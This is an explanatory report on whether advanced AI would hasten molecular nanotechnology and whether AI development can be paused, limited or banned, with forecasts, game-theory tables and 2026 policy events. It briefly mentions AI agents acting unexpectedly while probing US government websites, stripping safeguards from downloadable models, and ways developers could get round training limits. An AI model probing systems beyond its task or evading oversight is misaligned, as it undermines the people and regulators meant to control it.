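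He called advanced AI "inevitable" because countries were competing to build it, but he admitted that programming it would take new science, which put it "beyond firm projection". He thought molecular machines could get around this by mapping a brain cell by cell, so that engineers could build an electronic copy without understanding how the brain thinks. He expected the copy to think about a million times faster than the original, because electronic signals travel about that much faster than nerve signals. He pictured it as a water-cooled block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing 15 megawatts and doing a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds.

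Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, gave nanotechnology a smaller role. He expected ordinary chips to match the brain's speed and thought neuroscience might supply the software. He included nanotechnology only in an alternative he called "science-fiction-like", in which tiny machines take apart a frozen brain and record every neuron and synapse.

In 2005 Kurzweil argued that each technology could assist the other. He thought AI could solve the remaining design problems of molecular manufacturing, while molecular manufacturing could supply faster computers and robots small enough to scan a living brain. He expected nanotechnology to come first, in 2025, followed by AI in 2029.

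Writers on superintelligence have tended to expect AI to come first. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom listed advanced molecular manufacturing among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly.

### Combining the forecasts

Let *A* mean that advanced AI has arrived by some year, and *N* that somebody has built a nanofactory by then. The two forecasts combine as

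*P*(*N*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*N* given *A*) + *P*(not *A*) × *P*(*N* given not *A*)

Suppose the year is 2050, and the chance of a nanofactory without advanced AI is 5%. The table shows the overall chance of a nanofactory under three assumptions about how much AI would help. The numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of advanced AI by 2050 | AI makes a nanofactory 90% likely | AI makes it 40% likely | AI makes no difference |
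|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 22.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 73% | 33% | 5% |
| 100% | 90% | 40% | 5% |

A forecaster who goes from 80% to 100% confidence in AI should add 17 percentage points to the nanofactory forecast in the 90% column, 7 in the 40% column, and 0 in the last column.

Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, a nanofactory is certain only if AI would guarantee it. The laws of nature must allow a workable design, the AI must be able to find it, and somebody must choose to build it. A superintelligence might instead explain why no design can work. If there is a 50% chance that no workable design exists, no AI can raise the chance of a nanofactory above 50%.

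The date of AI's arrival matters too, because an AI that arrives in 2049 has only a year to help build a nanofactory by 2050. The 40% in the table could be an average over different arrival dates. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030, which would give a 50% chance of a nanofactory by 2050, and a 20% chance of arriving in 2045, which would give a 10% chance. The weighted average is (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.8, or 40%. A forecaster who shifts probability from AI arriving in 2045 to AI arriving in 2030 should therefore raise the nanofactory forecast, even if the chance of AI by 2050 stays the same.

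### AI didn't need nanofactories

Progress in AI so far is evidence against the idea that AI would have to wait for molecular manufacturing. Developers built today's models using chips patterned with light, and trained them on data instead of copying a brain. Kurzweil's date for nanotechnology has passed without a nanofactory, yet his date for AI looks more plausible than it did in 2005. If AI had needed molecular computers, the delay in nanotechnology would have delayed AI as well.

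Molecular manufacturing could still speed AI up. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 5 × 10¹² low-precision operations per second per watt. Drexler calculated that a molecular computer could execute 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, which would make it roughly 2,000 times as efficient if one instruction does as much as one of the B200's operations. AI companies would benefit enormously from that gain, though they have evidently made their progress so far without it.

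### Designing is faster than testing

AI has already helped with protein design, the first step of Drexler's 1986 plan. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2023 the biochemist David Baker's group reported on RFdiffusion, an AI program that designs proteins to bind to chosen targets. About a fifth of the designs they tested worked, a far higher share than with earlier methods, but the group still had to make the proteins to find out which ones worked.

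A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law shows how much such testing matters. If experiments that AI can't hurry take up a share *s* of a project's time, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If a project would take people twenty years, with 40% of that time spent on experiments, an AI that thinks a million times faster would finish it only 2.5 times faster, in eight years. If experiments took up only 10% of the time, it would finish in two years. Once an AI thinks a hundred times faster than people, further increases in speed hardly change the date, and the project can finish much sooner only if the experiments take less time.

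Drexler foresaw this objection and argued that experiments would slow AI engineers less than expected. He thought assemblers would make parts so precisely that engineers could calculate how they would behave instead of testing them. An AI with nanomachines could also build apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. These are good reasons to expect fast progress after the first assembler, but both advantages require assemblers, so neither would help build the first one. Until then, an AI would have to use existing instruments, or design better ones and wait for someone to build them.

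### An AI at the microscope

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, gave AI agents one of the most tedious jobs in atomic-scale work, preparing the microscope's tip. The microscope produces reliable images only if the tip ends in a suitable arrangement of atoms, which nobody can see directly. Experimenters therefore press the tip into the surface or apply a voltage pulse, take another image, and try again if it is no better. In one run, an agent applied two identical pulses, and the first made the tip worse while the second sharpened it.

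A human operator taught the agents the procedure, after which they worked alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 71 minutes to prepare a tip that had been deliberately spoiled. Claude Opus 5 took 116 minutes to prepare another tip while a positioning motor was jammed, a fault the operator had warned it about. A human expert checked both results. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, failed at the same task after receiving the same warning.

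The agents did worse when something broke without warning. When the motor first jammed, the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the glue, and ordered longer moves. Even after the operator explained the problem and raised the motor's voltage, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. In another run, the operator secretly fitted a bent tip. The agent noticed a problem but never identified it, though the operator couldn't get a good image with that tip either.

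In one failure, an agent spent 222 minutes on a run without finding a clean patch of crystal, then suggested replacing the tip. The operator turned the sample holder by hand, and the agent finished in 29 minutes. The software couldn't control the holder, so even a more capable model would have needed a person or another motor to turn it. These are only a few runs, with models that their makers have since surpassed, and preparing a tip is a long way from building anything. But they show that an AI can know the procedure and still lose hours to a fault in the equipment.

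The 2026 carbon-placing experiments avoided much of the trouble with tips by using identical molecules as tools, but an AI running them would still have to deal with failures that nobody can yet explain.

*From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, a 2026 review by the Nottingham group that includes Philip Moriarty, considers whether AI could take this kind of work as far as a nanofactory. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues think anything even remotely like atomically precise manufacturing would need an AI that controls the tip and corrects its own errors, and also a whole system of automatic decisions, from recognising what is in an image to choosing the next move. Some of the parts exist, as reinforcement learning has trained programs to pull single molecules out of a layer and to position single silver atoms.

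Simpler programs had already made thousands of precise moves to build an atomic memory before deep learning became popular. Building upwards is harder than moving atoms across a surface. When Alonso Perez and colleagues tried to set down copper atoms one at a time, they rarely achieved a clean run of single atoms, and the tip often dropped a small cluster instead. Other groups have been much more consistent over hundreds of transfers.

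Even if AI solved all of this, and one microscope placed a carbon atom every second without error, assembling a kilogram of carbon would take more than 10¹⁸ years. Perfect control of one tip might be enough to make a first part, if the chemistry worked, but large products would still require machines that build more machines.

### Nanotechnology as the last stage

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages in which AI might transform physical production. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise output about tenfold. Then robots take over the physical work, including building more robots. The last stage is nanotechnology, because smaller machines can copy themselves faster. Davidson and MacAskill call this stage atomically precise manufacturing in their January 2026 podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

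They expect this growth to start later than the rapid improvement of AI and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but it would need years to make millions of robots. Some research would also have to wait for new physical equipment.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. They guess that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings. If it takes *n* doublings, the time needed for robot production to approach its maximum speed is

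*n* × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*n* years

or two to ten years after robots can do all the work of making robots. If nanotechnology had to wait for that, it would arrive years after advanced AI, even with nothing else in the way.

Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI could develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before any robot boom. But they call their work a rough research note, and they don't estimate how hard nanotechnology is. Faster copying is a reason for an AI-run industry to build tiny machines, but it isn't evidence that the industry could build them. Davidson and Hadshar also write that "none of these phases are inevitable", since people may choose to stop.

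On present evidence, advanced AI would make a nanofactory much more likely, mainly by doing far more design work and running instruments day and night. It would also weaken one of the oldest explanations for the lack of progress, that too few people were working on the problem. But no one can justify the 90% column of the table, because AI can't guarantee that the chemistry will work.

### Which should come first?

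Bostrom (2009) warned that molecular nanotechnology might lead to weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or germ weapons. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that this was a reason to want superintelligence first, because a superintelligence could help people survive the arrival of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

Suppose nanotechnology on its own has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, and the arrival of superintelligence has a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80%.

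That advantage could disappear if people got superintelligence first by rushing. If haste raised its risk from 20% to more than 28%, letting nanotechnology come first would be safer. Bostrom recognised that if superintelligence arrived later, researchers would have more time to learn how to control it. Slowing nanotechnology would keep the preferred order without reducing that time, though it would achieve less if AI could soon recover the lost progress.

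The gap between the two arrivals matters as much as their order. Bostrom distinguished "state risks", which grow the longer people live in a dangerous situation, from "step risks", which come with a transition. Living with nanotechnological weapons is mostly a state risk, so a long wait for superintelligence would increase that risk. But if nanofactories soon led to AI, through cheap computers and brain scans, people would have little time to prepare for it. Bostrom called this dependence a "technology coupling", and warned that speeding up a desired technology can also bring an unwanted one.

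With AI so far ahead in 2026, nanotechnology is unlikely to come first. But Bostrom's argument depends on an AI that can protect people from nanotechnology, and an AI that can help build it might arrive earlier. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress could bring. If AI able to help design a nanofactory arrived in 2028, the first nanofactory in 2035, and an AI able to contain the danger in 2040, people would have no such protection for five years, even though AI had come first.

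## Can advanced AI still be delayed or forgone?

Bostrom's advice about which technology should come first is useful only if people can hold back the other one. Whether they can isn't an urgent question for nanofactories, which nobody is close to building, but it is for AI. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown, and that President Trump had said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

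### A small number of builders

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in his newsletter, Obsolete, in 2025 that AGI is not inevitable. He quotes Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which deliberately echoed Robert Oppenheimer. Lovely replies that technology comes from human choices, and that people have influenced those choices before. This argument applies to every technology, so it doesn't show that AI in particular can be stopped.

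In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) gives reasons specific to AI. He writes that even if superintelligence will come eventually, that is no reason to build it today, just as a person's eventual death is no reason to die now. He also denies that superintelligence is "10-inevitable", his term for bound to arrive within ten years.

His main evidence is how few people can build it. By his count, only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city, and they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward. Researchers move back and forth between the leading companies, which have all used much the same methods at the same time. North Korea built a nuclear bomb, but only the United States and China are in the AI race. Two companies is probably too low, since Google DeepMind also competes at the frontier, but even ten would be few for governments to regulate.

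The hardware also comes from few places. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory they use. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply of new AI computers, although China is working on replacements and smugglers have already got around American export controls.

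All this shows that a few governments could stop frontier AI, but not that they want to. Borretti thinks the companies have little political power to resist regulation, but that is doubtful when so much of the stock market depends on them. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger, on his blog Continuations, favours a slowdown but expects it to trigger a fall in share prices. He argues that a managed fall now would be better than an unmanaged one after companies have borrowed more. Politicians would still have to explain the losses to voters.

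### Copies and falling costs

Other observers expect the same small group of companies and countries to keep developing advanced AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He thinks only money and physical limits constrain either race, and in June he saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

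The spread of downloadable models makes restraint harder. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee in Congress published a report on Chinese models with weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download. The committees had investigated why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The companies used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

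The report also suggests how long a company can keep an ability from spreading by withholding a model. Anthropic had considered its Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an American developer reported that a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can remove that model's safeguards. Five months is a short lead in cybersecurity, though the comparison covers only one kind of ability and comes from a competitor of Zhipu.

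Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to Huawei's telephone network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The models are harder to trace than the equipment because users can rename them and build them into other products. Yet the committee's report recommends developing American alternatives, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them. If that policy works, it will increase the number of capable models that nobody can withdraw.

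Training also gets cheaper. Epoch AI measured a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, even if computers got no cheaper. Borretti's small group includes only people who can reach the frontier now, but many more will be able to build today's best model in 2031. A government that wanted to prevent that permanently would have to watch more people every year.

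The committee's report also contains some evidence for Borretti. It says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Developers who copy the leader's models will slow down if the leader stops. Nobody knows by how much, and the committee's chairs had a political reason to stress copying, but the finding weakens the claim that China would reach the same point just as soon without American companies.

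### What governments and companies did in 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on AI disclaimed one. The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly take a leading model off the market under existing law, but not that it could stop the company from training a better one in the meantime.

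Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar two days before the order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on developers to improve their models more slowly.

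Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. He agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, which is a reason to have someone else set the terms.

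OpenAI paused its own training twice, in July after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face, and in September after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Condon reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as AI advances. These were real pauses in development, but they were short, and OpenAI could end them whenever it chose.

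Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

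Talks between the United States and China have produced even less that anyone could enforce. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI's dangers. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Talks like these could lead to an agreement, but inspectors can't check compliance with the guardrails without knowing what they require.

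### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want each step past a limit to depend on adequate safeguards. They argue that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules, and say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

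Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and

perplexity = exp(average loss)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure it before the reinforcement learning stage of training, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do, and a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks a company could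 easily game the measure, for instance by leaving anything that resembled the test text out of its training data to stay within the limit.

The two companies now agree in public that limits may be necessary, and they have exchanged figures that companies usually keep secret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that publication showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. But neither company has yet given up a model because of an agreed limit.

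### Pauses, limits and bans

A deployment pause keeps a finished model from customers, while a limit on training prevents developers from making a stronger one. A permanent ban must do both indefinitely and apply to everyone.

| Measure | What inspectors would have to check | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in deployment | Which models customers can use, and who has the weights | Use the model secretly inside the company |
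| Limit on training | Where the chips are, what they are doing, and how capable the resulting model is | Spread the training over many sites, find better algorithms, or copy another model's outputs |
| Permanent ban | The same things in every country, plus chip production and research that makes training cheaper | Wait until the necessary computers are few enough to hide |

A pause in deployment is the easiest kind to check, because customers notice when a product disappears. But a company could still use the withdrawn model to develop its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That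 would help, though the evaluators would need the right to publish unfavorable findings.

Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of a running AI at 10²⁰ operations a second. The US government would begin by asking companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any larger training run.

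If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 116,000 chips would need 100 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. They would draw about 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A developer with only 10,000 chips would need more than three years.

Better algorithms would weaken the cap. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, after five years a developer could get the same result with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which fewer than 500 of the same chips could perform in 100 days. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and inspectors would soon be looking for computers that fit in an ordinary building. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz therefore prefers perplexity to computing power alone as a measure, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right one.

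Copying causes another difficulty. If a small model learns from a large model's outputs, Aguirre would count the large model's training towards the small one's total. That closes a loophole, but inspectors would have to find out where the training data came from. Wenger's "coarse but verifiable" agreement between the United States and China would be less precise, but that may be worth accepting because satellites can find a giant data centre much more easily than an inspector can measure a model's capability.

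### "If we don't, someone else will"

According to Lovely, people at AI companies commonly argue that if they don't build AGI, somebody less responsible will. Borretti answers that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and both have an interest in surviving. Whether he is right depends on the payoffs and on what each side believes about the other.

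Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If racing while the rival holds back is worth 4, because a lead is worth more than the extra danger, then each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, even if neither believes that AI is inevitable. They could each have had 3 by both holding back.

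If racing alone is worth only 2, because a rushed AI is dangerous even to the winner, each developer does best by doing what the other does. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. A developer who thinks AI is inevitable because others will never stop puts *q* near zero and therefore races. If both developers think this, both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right.

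Now suppose the developers agree to hold back and can inspect each other. If one secretly races, the other has an 80% chance of finding out in time to join in, so that both get 1. When racing alone is worth 4, a cheat facing an honest rival can expect 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. An honest developer facing a cheat can expect 0.8 instead of 0.

| Payoff from racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back, without inspection | With an 80% chance of detection |
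|---|---|---|
| 4 | No confidence is enough | More than 12.5% |
| 2 | More than 50% | More than 10% |

Inspection can therefore make restraint sensible even for developers who hardly trust each other. In the first row, it works only if the chance of detection is above one third. Inspection doesn't help if each side is certain that the other will cheat, because racing then yields 1 and honesty yields 0.8.

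Inspectors also have to detect secret projects early. In the arms-race scenario from *Unbounding the Future*, military planners find ways for the leading side to strike first, while defences look possible "in principle, but not in time". If AI progress became so fast that a lead of a few months was decisive, inspectors who discovered a secret project after six months would be too late.

Trust is harder when there are more competitors. If a developer benefits from holding back only if all four of its rivals do the same, and each rival is independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all four will is only 41%.

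Even if a rival is certain to race, joining the race isn't always justified. Suppose a careful developer's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a careless rival's would have a 20% chance. If the careful developer enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if competition makes both developers less careful, and their risks rise to 15% and 30%, the average is 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful developer had stayed out. People who argue that someone less responsible will build AI anyway need to estimate how much their own entry adds to the danger.

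### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000). He meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would allow small groups to cause mass destruction. Unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies wouldn't require rare materials or large facilities, and their products might copy themselves.

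Joy knew that this would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and America's decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology took the opposite position in 2003, in a founding statement that began "Preventing nanotechnology is impossible". Five years later, Treder wrote that calls for a moratorium or relinquishment had found little sympathy. He thought the benefits were too great to give up and that people should develop the technology as fast as they safely could, under sensible rules.

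No government tested the Center's claim that molecular manufacturing was impossible to prevent, because none tried to ban it. More than twenty-five years after Joy called for relinquishing the technology, nobody has built a nanofactory, owing to some mixture of scientific difficulty and neglect. The Center's claim therefore did not support its forecast dates, since a technology that is impossible to ban may still not arrive.

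Joy's fear of misuse by small groups applies much more to a downloaded model that can write cyberattacks than to frontier training. Training a frontier model today requires enormous facilities, as building the bomb did, and inspectors can look for them.

### Can the prediction make itself true?

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Borretti sees the same belief in several groups: company executives who conclude that they must build superintelligence first, national security officials who conclude that they must beat China, and many AI safety researchers who concentrate on making superintelligence go well and never consider preventing it.

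Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are direct evidence that this reasoning helped start one of the leading companies. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and concluded that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021, several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which added another competitor to the race.

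This doesn't prove that the belief caused the race. Google already owned DeepMind, so somebody would have been working on AGI even without OpenAI. Founders may also talk about inevitability to justify something they wanted to do for money, fame or curiosity. To measure the belief's effect, we would need to know what the same people would have done if they had thought AI could be stopped.

Other technologies show that calling something inevitable isn't enough to get it built. Advocates of molecular manufacturing called it inevitable for decades without attracting much money. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls an old report on people who hoped to clone humans and insisted that the science was almost ready. No birth of a human clone has yet been confirmed. Belief in inevitability probably has its greatest effect when a technology looks feasible but doesn't yet earn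 anything, as was the case with AGI in 2015. AI companies now have enormous revenues, which would give them good reason to continue even if nobody called AI inevitable.

The belief that advanced AI is inevitable can also change. Altman called technological progress "unstoppable" in 2021, but in November 2026 he and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

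### What a delay would gain and cost

Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive eventually, people could still affect what it was like. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

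The design of AI matters too. OpenAI wants its first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If the industry built its tools and data centres around a slightly faster model whose reasoning nobody can follow, switching later to one that reasons in readable text could be very expensive, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. A short delay before that choice could therefore have a lasting effect. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". He would go further than OpenAI and keep AI's general ability at about the human level, while developing powerful tools for particular jobs.

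Those who want to speed up AI reply that delay kills people. Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation could bring cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today, and perhaps end chronic pain. They consider full automation inevitable and conclude that people should hasten it. Amodei takes the argument about lives seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants to slow AI development because he thinks the work of preventing disasters needs time to catch up.

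A rough calculation shows what they disagree about. About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.3 billion. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 31 million lives. If AI also had some chance of killing everyone, the delay would save as many lives as it cost by lowering that chance by

31 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points

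Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the delay if a year of safety work would remove more than about a twenty-seventh of that risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should refuse, since even removing all of the risk wouldn't save enough lives to justify the delay. The answer also depends on whose lives count. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom included the vast number of people who might live in the future and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

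The calculation assumes that people use the time well. If companies stopped training for a year but kept buying chips, and computing power went on growing 3.6-fold a year, their first training run afterwards could be 3.6 times as large as the last one before the pause. Safety researchers would then face a bigger jump in ability than if training had never stopped. A limit on chip purchases would reduce the jump, but it would also lower chipmakers' sales and share prices, which would make the pause harder for a government to maintain.
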